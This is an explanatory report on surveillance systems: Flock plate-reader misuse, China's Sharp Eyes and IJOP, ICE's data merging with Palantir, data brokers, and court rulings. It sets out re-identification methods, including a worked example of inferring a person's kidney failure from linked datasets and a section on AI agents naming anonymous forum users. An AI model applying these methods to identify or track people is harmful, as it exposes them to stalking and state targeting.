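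ProPublica found in 2022 that households in Chicago's majority-Black and majority-Hispanic postcodes had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas, even though the cameras do not detect the driver's race. Some cameras stand on wide, fast roads that encourage speeding, and Black and Hispanic residents are more likely to live near such roads. A flat fine also takes a larger share of a poor household's income, and penalties for late payment make this worse. The city could reduce the disparity by redesigning the roads to slow drivers down.

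### One platform for parking and crowds

Shanghai's Pudong district tried to combine many kinds of enforcement in its city brain. A district centre sits above platforms for each town, which sit above smaller ones for neighbourhoods. By 2019 the centre was connected to 341 other systems, including public security, as Cao (2019) reported in China Daily.

Parts of Pudong's "City Brain" were in use. Roadside cameras identified construction trucks, and police and city officials received alerts within minutes if one was speeding or had left rubbish in the open, according to *Pudong's futuristic 'City Brain' can foresee the future*, an article by the Shanghai news outlet SHINE. During the pandemic, one town's cameras also tracked people who had returned from areas with outbreaks. SHINE took its account from district officials.

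Ryan and colleagues found that a 2023 tender for Zhangjiang, a town in Pudong, called for software to detect illegally parked cars, street vendors, badly parked shared bicycles and, in their translation, "drying bicycles on the street". The last item probably refers to laundry. KrASIA's *SenseTime’s AI makes sure you park your shared bike properly* reports that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company with a similar product, explained "disorderly drying" as hanging clothes in the wrong place. The Zhangjiang tender described its plan to enforce such rules without an officer on the spot as a "contactless, and kind governance method".

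The town also wanted the platform to monitor crowds in real time and raise alarms, which it could pass up to the city brain. The tender did not specify what sort of crowd should trigger an alarm, which might be a crush outside a metro station or a protest outside a government office. Once the town has the cameras and computers, detecting a new kind of event mostly takes new software, so an official who bought the system for bicycles can use it on demonstrators at little extra cost.

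All this describes what the town wanted to buy. Ryan and colleagues could not tell how the automatic fines would work. Drones might issue tickets, or the system might identify a car's owner and fine them electronically.

Police in Shenzhen did publicly shame jaywalkers. Pedestrians have no number plates, so police used facial recognition to identify offenders and showed their pictures on a roadside screen. The South China Morning Post reported that one junction had displayed 13,930 offenders in ten months by early 2018. Later that year, a camera in Ningbo photographed an advertisement on a passing bus and identified the woman pictured, Dong Mingzhu, head of the appliance maker Gree, as a jaywalker. Her picture went up on the screen before anyone noticed the mistake. Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026) reports that facial recognition has also been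 used to issue tickets for jaywalking and illegal parking in China.

### A network that keeps every car

Flock Safety, which started with a camera in an Atlanta neighbourhood in 2017, runs the best-known tracking network in the United States. Its more than 120,000 cameras cover over 6,000 communities and record 20 billion plate scans a month, according to *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The country has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so the average is about 70 scans per vehicle per month. The cameras will record a car that commutes through a city much more often than that, and may never record one on a farm.

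The cameras also record a car's make, model, colour and any alterations, as OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) describes. An officer without a plate number can therefore search for a white minivan with bumper stickers, for instance. Officers can also put a plate on a "hot list" and receive an alert whenever a camera records it. They don't need a warrant to run a search or set up an alert, though courts have begun to consider limits on location tracking.

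A camera costs a police department about $3,000 a year, which even a small town can afford. Departments can then exchange data with each other, which turns thousands of local purchases into a national system. When police in Lubbock, Texas, looked for one Tennessee plate in March 2025, their search reached 5,966 networks.

Flock credits its cameras with helping in about a million police investigations in a year and finding about 10,000 missing people, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). These figures don't show how many of those cases police would have solved anyway. But a record of passing plates should help police find a stolen car or an abducted child, and some politicians who worry about privacy, including the mayor of Austin, accept that.

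### Abortion, protest and immigration

In 2025 an official in Johnson County, Texas, searched 83,345 number-plate cameras across nearly the whole country and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". Many of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. Police described the case as a missing-person investigation, but documents obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, show that deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a foetus and asked prosecutors about charges.

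EFF also obtained logs of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. In EFF's analysis, more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving only the word "protest" as the reason. Some of these may have concerned real crimes, and a few were attempts to find people who had threatened the protesters. They made up fewer than one in 12,000 of all searches. But about 20 percent of all searches, some 2.4 million, had reasons as vague as "investigation" or "suspect", so nobody can tell from the logs what they were for.

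Flock had some idea that police might use its products this way. In a company webinar that 404 Media obtained, a presenter showed police a dashboard for monitoring a protest, with floor plans of nearby buildings and video from cameras inside businesses.

Immigration officers have several ways into the data even though Flock has no contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency:

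- **Asking local police.** 404 Media found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus, some as informal favours.
- **Direct access.** At least eight police agencies in Washington state shared their networks with the Border Patrol in 2025, according to UWCHR's *Leaving the Door Wide Open*, from the University of Washington's human rights centre. The Border Patrol searched the networks of ten more that had not explicitly agreed to share.
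- **Hot lists.** Many forces check passing cars against an FBI list, part of which targets immigrants on ICE's behalf, according to EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026). An officer doesn't have to search for anything, because the camera raises an alert.

A town's promise not to use its cameras for immigration enforcement does little to stop outside agencies from doing so. Virginia police departments made that promise, yet outside agencies ran nearly 3,000 immigration searches of the state's network in a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In Texas, police even searched data from school districts' plate readers to help federal immigration officers, Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported.

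### Officers who looked up people they knew

A police chief in a small Georgia town used Flock's number-plate camera system to search for his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. He sometimes texted the woman within minutes about where she had been. She looked for hidden cameras at home and had a mechanic check her car for trackers before he told her that he was using Flock. She later found the searches on a website that collects police logs. Police arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

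The Washington Post counted at least 50 officers charged with misusing plate readers or accused of it by authorities, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators alleged that the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners or women they wanted to meet. Flock has 140,000 active users, and 50 is about one in 2,800 of that number. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, argues that misuse is inevitable and that the company's logs help to catch it.

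The logs help only if somebody reads them. Flock's tool for checking searches for odd patterns was optional, and about a third of the company's 7,000 law enforcement agencies had used it by August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), from the Institute for Justice, a civil liberties law firm, lists 197 incidents of misuse and error. About a quarter date from August 2026 alone, when newspapers and worried councils were prompting audits. Misuse is unlikely to have increased four- or fivefold that summer, so earlier counts probably missed many incidents. In Lufkin, Texas, a grand jury indicted an officer on 100 felony counts after he allegedly ran more than 10,000 searches for his former girlfriend and people she knew.

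Flock then announced that it would require case codes and audits and cut the default retention period from 30 days to seven (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Fortune (2026) reports that customers have until 1 January to adopt the safeguards and that software will lock out users whose searches look abnormal.

The lockouts seem the most useful of these for preventing stalking, because a person who searches for the same woman every night leaves an obvious pattern. A required code is easier to get round. In Norfolk, Virginia, one officer repeatedly gave "la la la la" as his reason for searching, and nobody noticed. A shorter retention period barely hinders a stalker who wants to know where someone is now, though it protects people from searches for where they were three weeks ago.

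How much it would hinder detectives is less clear. Flock says roughly 90 percent of searches fall within a week of the data's collection. The ACLU quotes that figure but points out that agencies can still choose longer periods. FCPS, the police force of Fort Collins, Colorado, found that only 51.8 percent of its own searches in one month of 2026 looked back seven days or less, while 38.7 percent looked back 22 to 30 days. Those figures show how far back officers searched, but not how often the older records solved a case.

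### Towns that switched the cameras off

On 26 August 2026 Tempe, a Democratic-leaning city in Arizona, switched off its Flock cameras, and three hours later nearby Cave Creek, which leans Republican, did the same. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse. The mayor said the cameras had helped officers but "the risk of misuse is too great".

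Those audits may have checked for the wrong thing. EFF's logs show that Tempe police ran three searches in June 2025 and gave a No Kings protest, one of a series of rallies against the Trump administration, as the reason. They were apparently looking across 425 networks for any red vehicle on the road at a certain time. An audit that checks whether officers followed the rules will pass such a search if the rules allow it. Cave Creek objected to the sharing itself, because the town could not protect its residents' data once outside agencies had access.

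Secure Justice, a campaign group, counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot. The 214 make up about one in 28 of the communities Flock covers. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* reports that Florida barred plate readers from state highways and that the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Los Angeles police declined to renew their contract because of terms that they said gave the company ownership of the data, although Flock maintains that customers own it. A city audit had found that officers investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen.

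Voters in League City, Texas, rejected the cameras in November. Councils elsewhere covered theirs with bags, but police in Excelsior Springs, Missouri, disclosed that their cameras had kept capturing data while covered, according to Crow's Nest. On 2 December Flock told employees it would lay off about 28 percent of them, after cutting its staff by 18 percent in October (Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*). Investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion in April.

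### How London's charging cameras became police cameras

Britain built its tracking network through the police. Forces send plate readings to a national database, which received about 50 million a day by the late 2010s. It keeps them for up to 12 months, about 50 times as long as Flock's new default. Unlike Tempe, a British town that disliked this could not cancel a contract, because the system belongs to the police nationally.

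Some of London's cameras were originally there to check whether drivers entering the centre had paid the congestion charge, which the city introduced in 2003. The cameras have to read every plate, including those of drivers who owe nothing, but the charging authority has little use for a reading once it has settled the payment.

In 2007 the Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, exempted the Metropolitan Police from parts of data protection law so that the force could receive number-plate readings in bulk for national security. In 2015 Mayor Boris Johnson allowed the force to use them for ordinary crime as well. In 2022 his successor, Sadiq Khan, approved police access to the cameras of the enlarged Ultra Low Emission Zone, which charges drivers of more polluting vehicles. Siân Berry, a Green member of the London Assembly, objected that Khan had not consulted the public.

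There was a reasonable case for each decision, since the cameras were already there and police could use the data. But Londoners had debated a traffic charge and later a pollution charge, while each expansion also gave police a larger tracking network. The emission zone has covered every London borough since August 2023. Drivers who buy a cleaner car to avoid the charge still have their plate read every time they pass a camera.

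## Joining records into one file on a person

A plate reader logs cars, a hotel logs guests and a phone network logs SIM cards. To follow one person through all three, police have to work out which records belong to that person. Once software has matched the records, it can sort them by time, link the person to other people and alert an officer when a new record appears.

### From separate records to an alert

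Records are easy to join when all of a person's records carry the same number. In China people show a national identity card to buy a train ticket, stay in a hotel or register a phone, so police can join those records on the card number. Elsewhere software often has to compare names, birth dates and addresses and score how well each pair of records matches. "Jon Smith, born 5 April 1980" and "John Smith, born 4 May 1980", both at one address, are probably the same man, whose birthday somebody wrote as 5/4/1980 and somebody else read the American way. Software that accepts too low a score as a match puts different people in one file, while requiring too high a score leaves one person's records in separate files.

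Software can also link a phone to a face when both repeatedly appear in the same place. *A Surveillance Net Blankets China’s Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (Mozur and Krolik, 2019) described such a system at an apartment complex in Zhengzhou. Over four days, according to data The New York Times obtained, scanners detected more than 67,000 phones and cameras captured about 8,700 different faces. The system matched about 3,000 phones with faces, with varying confidence. That is under 5 percent of the phones, and about a third of the faces if each matched face had one phone.

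The next step is to arrange the records into a timeline, which can identify someone even without a name. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95 percent of them.

Software then draws a graph of contacts, with a point for each person and a line between two people who phone each other, share a hotel room or appear together on camera. The line gets stronger the more often they meet. The method can mistake commuters who take the same train every morning for close friends.

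Alerts are rules that the software applies to each new record. ChinaFile found that in 2016 officials in a district of Jinan, in eastern China, wanted a text message whenever a car entered their area for the first time. Two counties in Gansu asked for daily point scores for everyone on camera, with points for appearing in a "high-risk zone" or for entering an area and not leaving it.

### An invented example

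Suppose a town has three harmless datasets. The bus company publishes journeys by card number, without names. The library posts the names of people who sign up for its evening talks. The health service lists the addresses of its clinics.

Anna Berg is the only person who signed up for all four talks in March. Card 5519 is the only bus card that reached the library stop in the half hour before each one. If the town has 20,000 cards and each has a 1 in 50 chance of reaching the stop in that half hour by coincidence, about eight unrelated cards would still fit after two talks (20,000 ÷ 50²). After four, the expected number is 0.003. The card is therefore almost certainly Berg's if she came by bus, although a coincidence is somewhat more likely because some people commute to that stop regularly.

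The same card goes to Quarry Road at 7.40 every Monday, Wednesday and Friday and leaves shortly after noon. The only clinic there is a dialysis unit, and dialysis patients typically go three times a week for about four hours. Berg probably has kidney failure, which none of the three datasets mentions. But she might instead be a cleaner who works mornings at the clinic. If somebody enters "kidney failure" in her file, everyone who reads it later will see a guess recorded as a fact.

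### Sharp Eyes and the police handbook

China's main attempt to join its surveillance systems is Sharp Eyes, or Xueliang, whose name recalls a saying of Mao's praising people who spied on one another. Nine state and Party bodies issued the founding document in 2015, according to ChinaFile's *The Surveillance Bureaucracy*. Sharp Eyes was to extend earlier urban programmes to the countryside, connect the rural and urban systems, and put all "key public spaces" on camera by the end of 2020. Purchases that mentioned it totalled more than 14 billion renminbi, about $2.1 billion, between 2016 and 2020.

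In 2020 the result was still an "unfinished patchwork", in ChinaFile's words. Police bodies made up only about 65 percent of the buyers in the contracts it examined, and the rest included urban management offices and Party commissions.

The 2018 police handbook from Tsinghua University shows what a finished system might look like. It proposes a single code for each of China's 1.3 billion people. A computer would calculate the code from several identifiers, so even someone without an identity card could have one. Screenshots from Hunan province show hotel check-ins in real time, train and plane journeys, bank records and a graph of who phones whom. The software warns officers when a "high risk" person arrives in their area. One screen counts the ex-convicts, drug addicts and members of ethnic minorities who live there.

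A handbook shows a system at its best. NetAskari's writers recall that police sometimes met them at the station when they arrived in a sensitive region. They also note that many officers lacked the training to enter data properly.

### How the IJOP worked

The best account of the IJOP, Xinjiang's police data system, is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a copy of the app that Xinjiang's police and officials use to communicate with the system, and hired Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer it. The researchers read the code and rebuilt many of the screens, but they had no password, so they never saw the central system or its records.

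The platform drew on data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Some checkpoint gates also read the identifying codes of people's phones without notifying the owners. Officials collected a lot of information themselves. The Xinjiang authorities had sent 200,000 of them on regular visits to people's homes since 2014, and the app prompted them to enter a person's height, blood type, bank account and religious and political status.

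The behaviours it flagged were mostly legal and often dull:

- using more electricity than normal
- having a phone, identity card or car that had gone "off-grid"
- driving a car that belonged to someone else
- leaving one's registered area without permission, or staying abroad "too long"
- being related to somebody who had a new phone number

Officers also had to look for 51 internet tools, among them WhatsApp and various virtual private networks, which hide what a user does online.

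The platform turned each flag into a task for an officer. When it flagged electricity use, it sent the officer the dates and meter readings. The officer asked about them, chose a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation, farm work or "no explanation", and recorded whether the police should investigate further. To flag cars, the platform used a rule that made drivers swipe their identity cards before refuelling. If the card did not belong to the car's registered owner, an officer had to find out why.

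Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the system consisted of simple "if a, then b" rules, though it could not tell what the central computers did with the data. The hard part was the human labour, and one official wrote of colleagues whose eyes were red from the work. The app also scored officials on how well they completed tasks, and the authorities detained officials they thought disloyal. Officials therefore had little reason to give a neighbour the benefit of the doubt, and some of the people the platform flagged ended up in political education camps.

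Chinese authorities justified the surveillance as counter-terrorism. The app told officers to check phones for violent material, but it also covered details with no apparent connection to terrorism, such as a relative's new phone number.

### The Zhangjiakou platform

In January 2026 Marc Hofer, a former China correspondent who writes NetAskari, opened an unsecured police website and found his photograph and passport number. The site, named the Dynamic Control Platform for Overseas Personnel, covered Zhangjiakou, a skiing city near Beijing. It held close to 12,000 entries, according to NDTV's *How China's Surveillance Network Follows Foreigners Into Their Homes*, which relays a New York Times investigation. The entries included more than 700 foreign residents, people from Hong Kong and Taiwan, fugitives, and over 300 foreign journalists, some of whom had never been to the city.

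In NetAskari's *Sharp Eyes*, Hofer reports that the files listed a person's train carriage and seat, hotels and hospital visits, and included photographs taken of them by a ski resort's face-scanning gates. The files also had a field for petrol purchases, which he guesses reflects official fear of protesters setting themselves on fire. Students' files gave their religion and the times cameras recorded them entering the campus. Zheng (2026) reports in *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* that the platform also drew graphs of who met whom and could alert police as soon as a journalist marked "trackable" entered the area.

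It was a test system with no live data. Some fields were blank or held dummy text, and every person had the same risk score of 63 percent, which was evidently a placeholder. The site was gone by May, and it is unclear whether police ever used the system in their work. A log listed recent logins from several police stations, but officers may have been trying it out.

The journalists' files are stronger evidence. Their photographs came from visa applications in Beijing, so whoever built the site had access to government records from outside Zhangjiakou. One file recorded Sophia Yan, a former correspondent for The Telegraph, 78 times at a single intersection, as well as in supermarkets and underground stations, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *The mysterious database that provides clues to China's foreign surveillance*. Some Chinese agency had therefore linked camera sightings to her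 name. Nobody has shown that police in an ordinary city can do this for any visitor on any day.

### Merging federal records in the United States

American agencies have long kept tax, health and immigration records separate, and Congress tried to limit merging such files in the Privacy Act of 1974. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove what he called information silos. ICE, the deportation agency, has since sought records from several agencies, and it relies on software from Palantir, an American data analysis company.

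Palantir has run ICE's Investigative Case Management system since 2014. Agents can use it to search connected databases for a person's schooling, relatives, jobs, phone records and addresses (Feng and Stanley, 2026, *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*, ACLU). The system includes records on US citizens. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay $30 million for an extension, ImmigrationOS, to help select people for deportation and follow each case through to removal. Another Palantir tool uses generative AI to summarise and translate tips from the public.

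A newer app, ELITE, puts possible deportation targets on a map. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed that agents can open a file on each person and see a "confidence score" for their address, and that ICE uses the map to find places where many such people may live. The addresses come from sources including the health department and, apparently, a commercial data broker. ICE agents testified that the app also shows how many people in a location have an "immigration nexus", a label that can cover naturalised citizens.

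If an 80 percent score meant what it appears to mean, agents who visited 100 such addresses would find the wrong household at about 20. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain* points out that a score alone does not establish the probable cause a judge needs for a search warrant. The Department of Homeland Security describes ELITE's AI output as limited and promises that people check it. Palantir's chief executive argues that the company's tools protect civil liberties by restricting what officials can see. The software may well be able to restrict what they see, but ICE sets the restrictions.

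Tax records were difficult to match. Under an April 2025 agreement, ICE asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) about 1.28 million people. The IRS could verify only 47,289, or less than 4 percent, largely because it needed an address from ICE to compare with its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Defends ICE Data Sharing on Appeal, Despite Disclosure Error*. The IRS admitted that in under 5 percent of those cases it had given ICE an address when the one ICE supplied was incomplete.

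Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled in February 2026 that the IRS had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" by disclosing taxpayer information to ICE, according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). She apparently counted every disclosure for which the IRS had failed to make sure that ICE's request met the law's conditions. A federal appeals court has since upheld her block on the sharing, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*.

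The government had more success in court over Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that it could share basic details, such as addresses, of immigrants without legal status in the states that had sued. He found that sharing such details was "clearly authorized by law", the Washington Examiner reported in *Federal judge rules Trump administration can share illegal immigrants’ Medicaid data*. Homeland Security called the ruling a victory for taxpayers.

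On 7 January the Medicaid agency sent ICE more data than it should have. The file covered millions of people, including many who were in the country legally, according to LAist's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). ICE was supposed to delete it. In July the Medicaid agency sent the same file again by mistake, and when ICE searched its computers, it found that half a dozen users still had the January copy. ICE had also passed the data to Palantir in a Microsoft Teams chat.

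Palantir replied that its customers control their own data and that the file was gone. ICE said it had deleted the second file without using it for enforcement, but an official conceded that the agency could not be certain it had found every copy. In September the judge barred ICE from the Medicaid data of immigrants with valid visas, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* in Becker's Physician Leadership.

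### How advertisers recognise the same person

Advertising companies want to know whether a person who saw an advertisement for shoes on a phone later bought the shoes on a laptop. To find out, they keep identity graphs, which link a person's email addresses, devices, household and purchases.

The most reliable link between records is usually an email address. A shop and a news site can each turn a customer's address into a hash, a string of characters that doesn't reveal the original. The same address always gives the same hash under the same method, so a third company that receives both hashes can tell that the two customers are the same person. For this reason, the US Federal Trade Commission has warned companies not to call hashed data anonymous. When people haven't logged in, companies use software to guess which devices belong together. For example, a phone, a tablet and a television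 that use the same home internet connection every night probably belong to one household.

Data brokers, which collect and sell personal data about people who are not their customers, add offline records such as property deeds and loyalty card data. The French advertising group Publicis said in 2025 that its data covered about four billion people.

A big graph can still be wrong about the people in it. In 2019 Nico Neumann, Catherine Tucker and Timothy Whitfield tested more than 90 audience categories from 19 data brokers. For a single trait such as gender, the brokers' profiles did between 0 and 77 percent better than picking people at random. Showing razors to the wrong person costs an advertiser a fraction of a cent, but the same mistake matters far more when an immigration officer buys the data.

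### Naming anonymous accounts with language models

All these methods need something to match on, such as an address or a device, but large language models can work from ordinary writing. Someone posting under a nickname may mention a city in one comment, a thesis topic in another and a dog's name in a third. An investigator could always combine these details by hand, but it took hours for each account.

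In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, after removing their names. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, gave a language model with web search 24 interviews in which scientists discussed a particular piece of work. The model linked six interviews to specific publications, which in some cases was enough to identify the scientist.

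Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues ran larger tests in 2026. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their real identities, and removed the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent with internet access then correctly named about two thirds of them. When it gave a name, it was right about nine times in ten, and each attempt cost a few dollars. These users had never tried to hide their identities, though, so the success rate for a careful whistleblower should be lower.

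The researchers also matched accounts between two large collections of text. A model extracted clues from each account, a search found the most similar candidates, and a model compared those in detail. When the system was set so that 90 percent of its matches were right, it found up to 68 percent of the true pairs, while the best older method found almost none.

The more a person has written, the easier it is to link their accounts. In a test on Reddit film discussions, the system could match about 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both places, but 48 percent of those who had mentioned more than ten. An account with a handful of posts is still fairly safe, but a stranger with a few dollars may well be able to identify someone who has chatted under one nickname for ten years.

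### Who may search

| System | Who can search it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Hunan police platform, 2018 | Officers with access | A login and internal permission, but no court order, in NetAskari's reading |
| IJOP app | Police and other officials | A name, address or identity number; a superior's approval for the "full profile", according to Human Rights Watch |
| ICE case management | ICE agents | An account, but no warrant for records the government already holds |
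| IRS addresses | ICE, through the IRS | A request that meets the conditions of tax law |
| Advertising identity graph | Paying customers | A contract |
| Public posts, with a language model | Anyone | A few dollars |

On paper, an officer in Xinjiang faced stricter rules for getting the full profile than one in Hunan. Those rules did little to protect the person in the file, because the officer's superior was running the same campaign. The IRS's conditions protected taxpayers only once someone outside both agencies enforced them.

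Warrant requirements in the United States offer limited protection because they mainly govern how police obtain information. Once a record is lawfully in a government database, an agent can usually search it without going to a judge.

People in Xinjiang had no formal way to learn what the IJOP held about them. The Zhangjiakou site was easier to access because its login page had the username and password already filled in. Americans can sue over data sharing, as taxpayer groups and more than 20 states did, but only after someone finds out about it. Since January 2026, Californians have also been able to use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their records.

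## How company data reaches the state

A state can order a company to hand over its records, buy them, accept them as a favour or take them without the company's knowledge. Deleting a record from a data broker's files closes only one of these routes.

In 2019, police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, got a warrant that made Google search its users' location records for phones near the scene. The case led to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). ICE paid for access to phone locations in autumn 2025, when it signed a $2.3 million contract for software that includes a tool for searching them, according to Resch's article *Surveillance for Sale* in Criminal Legal News.

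Companies also help voluntarily, as Flock's customers do when they share plate readings. Amazon told a US senator in 2022 that it had given footage from its Ring doorbells to police 11 times that year without the owners' consent, because it judged the cases to be emergencies. Agencies have also gained access covertly. In 2013, documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden showed that American and British agencies had tapped the private links that Google and Yahoo each used between their data centres.

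A company can challenge an order or turn down an offer, but it can't contest a tap it doesn't know about. In all three cases, the people in the records rarely find out.

### From a weather app to an agent's screen

Suppose a woman in Phoenix lets a free weather app use her location. An automated auction decides which firm can show her an advertisement in the app. In less than a second, the auction sends her coordinates, phone model and advertising ID to dozens or hundreds of marketing firms. The ID is a string of characters that lets advertisers recognise the same phone in different apps. The winner shows her an advertisement, but the losing firms also receive her data and can keep it. An average European's data is sent out this way a few hundred times a day, according to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

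A firm that lost the auction sells what it collected to a data broker. One large American broker, Gravy Analytics, claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Its subsidiary Venntel sold the data to government customers, and another company, Babel Street, offered a search tool for it called Locate X. A government agent can draw a shape around a clinic on Locate X's map, see which phones were there and trace where any of them went before and after. The woman's phone is at one address at night and another during working hours, which is usually enough to work out her name. Other companies sell lists that match advertising IDs to names and home addresses.

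Her journey is a composite, but a Norwegian journalist, Martin Gundersen, traced a similar one in 2020. He used European data protection law to demand his records and learned that Venntel held tens of thousands of his locations. The data came from apps on his phone, including a weather app, and reached Venntel through other brokers. Tracking code in the apps had reported his location directly. Such code is the other main source of location data, besides advertising auctions. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has acknowledged that some of its data came from those auctions.

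ICE's newer tool, Webloc, comes from the American company Penlink. Contract documents that Citizen Lab obtained describe records from up to 500 million devices, going back up to three years. One screenshot shows 81 GPS positions recorded over five days for a man in Abu Dhabi who had 141 apps on his phone. Penlink told Citizen Lab that its suppliers get users' consent and filter out sensitive places, but Citizen Lab could not establish who those suppliers were. Even if a user agreed to let a weather app see her location, that is weak consent to a police search of the data three years later.

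The location trails have gaps. Venntel advertised 15 billion points a day from 250 million devices, or 60 per device, and Gravy's figures work out to 17 per device. Google's location records held about 720 a day. Much advertising data is also wrong, and when GPS is unavailable, brokers may guess a phone's city from its internet address. Citizen Lab argues that errors don't matter in targeted surveillance as long as the target's phone is in the data. Errors and gaps matter more when police are trying to find out who was at a crime scene, because a wrong position can make a suspect of someone who wasn't there, and the culprit's phone may be missing from the data.

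### Who has bought it and what the reviews found

Resch compiled these purchases from procurement records, lawsuits and press reports:

| Buyer | Supplier or tool | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CBP | Venntel, 2019–2020 | More than $2 million |
| CBP | Babel Street, 2020 | Nearly $3 million |
| Secret Service | Babel Street, 2019 | More than $600,000 |
| Drug Enforcement Administration | Venntel, 2018 | $25,000; soon cancelled |
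| Iowa Air National Guard unit | Locate X, one year | Just over $35,000 |
| ICE | Penlink, including Webloc, 2025 | $2.3 million |

The IRS and US Special Operations Command have also bought phone-location data or tools. Webloc's customers include police in Los Angeles, Dallas, Baltimore and Tucson. Hungary's domestic intelligence service and El Salvador's national police have also bought it. It is unclear whether British police use it. When Citizen Lab asked, five forces said they held no information on it, and 39 would neither confirm nor deny.

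In 2023, the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, its internal watchdog, found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken the department's privacy rules, partly by failing to complete required assessments before they bought the data. Logs showed more than 55,000 searches at CBP and 16,000 at ICE. Some staff shared accounts, which makes it hard to tell who searched for whom, and one CBP employee had used the data to track colleagues. The Inspector General recommended that CBP and ICE stop using the data until they had completed the assessments. Both later said they had stopped, but ICE then signed the Penlink contract.

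The department's own privacy staff had raised concerns earlier and temporarily halted projects that used Venntel data. Internal review can evidently delay a purchase, but the department still went on to make another one.

In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, accused Gravy and Venntel of selling data that exposed visits to churches and medical facilities. It also rejected the idea that an advertising ID makes a person anonymous. The resulting order restricts their sale of data about sensitive places, but it has exceptions for national security and law enforcement, which cover the customers Venntel was set up to serve.

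### Why a purchase seemed to need no warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police need a warrant from a judge for most criminal investigations that involve a search. In the 1970s the Supreme Court made a large exception, the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), it held that a man had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the cheques and deposit slips his bank kept, since he had given them to the bank voluntarily. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a person dials. Police could obtain such records without a warrant because doing so did not count as a "search" under the Fourth Amendment.

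*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained records of the phone masts that a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The court held that getting seven days or more of such records was a search, because they reveal far more about a life than a cheque does, and because people don't share them in any ordinary sense, since a phone creates them just by being switched on.

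The police in *Carpenter* had demanded the records from phone companies. Agencies concluded that they could still buy similar data, because brokers sell it willingly and not under compulsion. ICE also argued, in a heavily redacted memo, that the data was different because it carried advertising IDs instead of names or phone numbers. This second argument is weaker, because Webloc's sales documents describe its purpose as finding the person behind the device.

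Resch found no court that had directly ruled on whether such purchases are lawful. The vendors' terms help explain why. Locate X's conditions forbid customers to cite its data in court or use it to apply for a warrant. If an agent uses the tool for a lead and then gathers other evidence, the defendant may never learn that there was a purchase to challenge.

### The geofence ruling

The Midlothian warrant covered every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Police call this kind of search area a geofence. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In the Midlothian case, Google first supplied anonymous data for 19 users. Officers picked nine, saw where those phones had gone over two hours, and then got the names of three people, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

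On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that getting his location data was a search. The government had argued that two hours of movements reveal little. Justice Elena Kagan replied for the majority that two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that police were choosing those hours from a record of all movements. The government also pointed out that users have to switch on Google's Location History. Kagan wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires a similar step, and that Google had pressed users to take it without making clear how closely it would track them.

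The court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. That court may well uphold the conviction even if the warrant was invalid, because the officers relied on it in good faith. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling would change nothing for Chatrie and concerned an obsolete technique. He had a point about the technique, since Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer these warrants.

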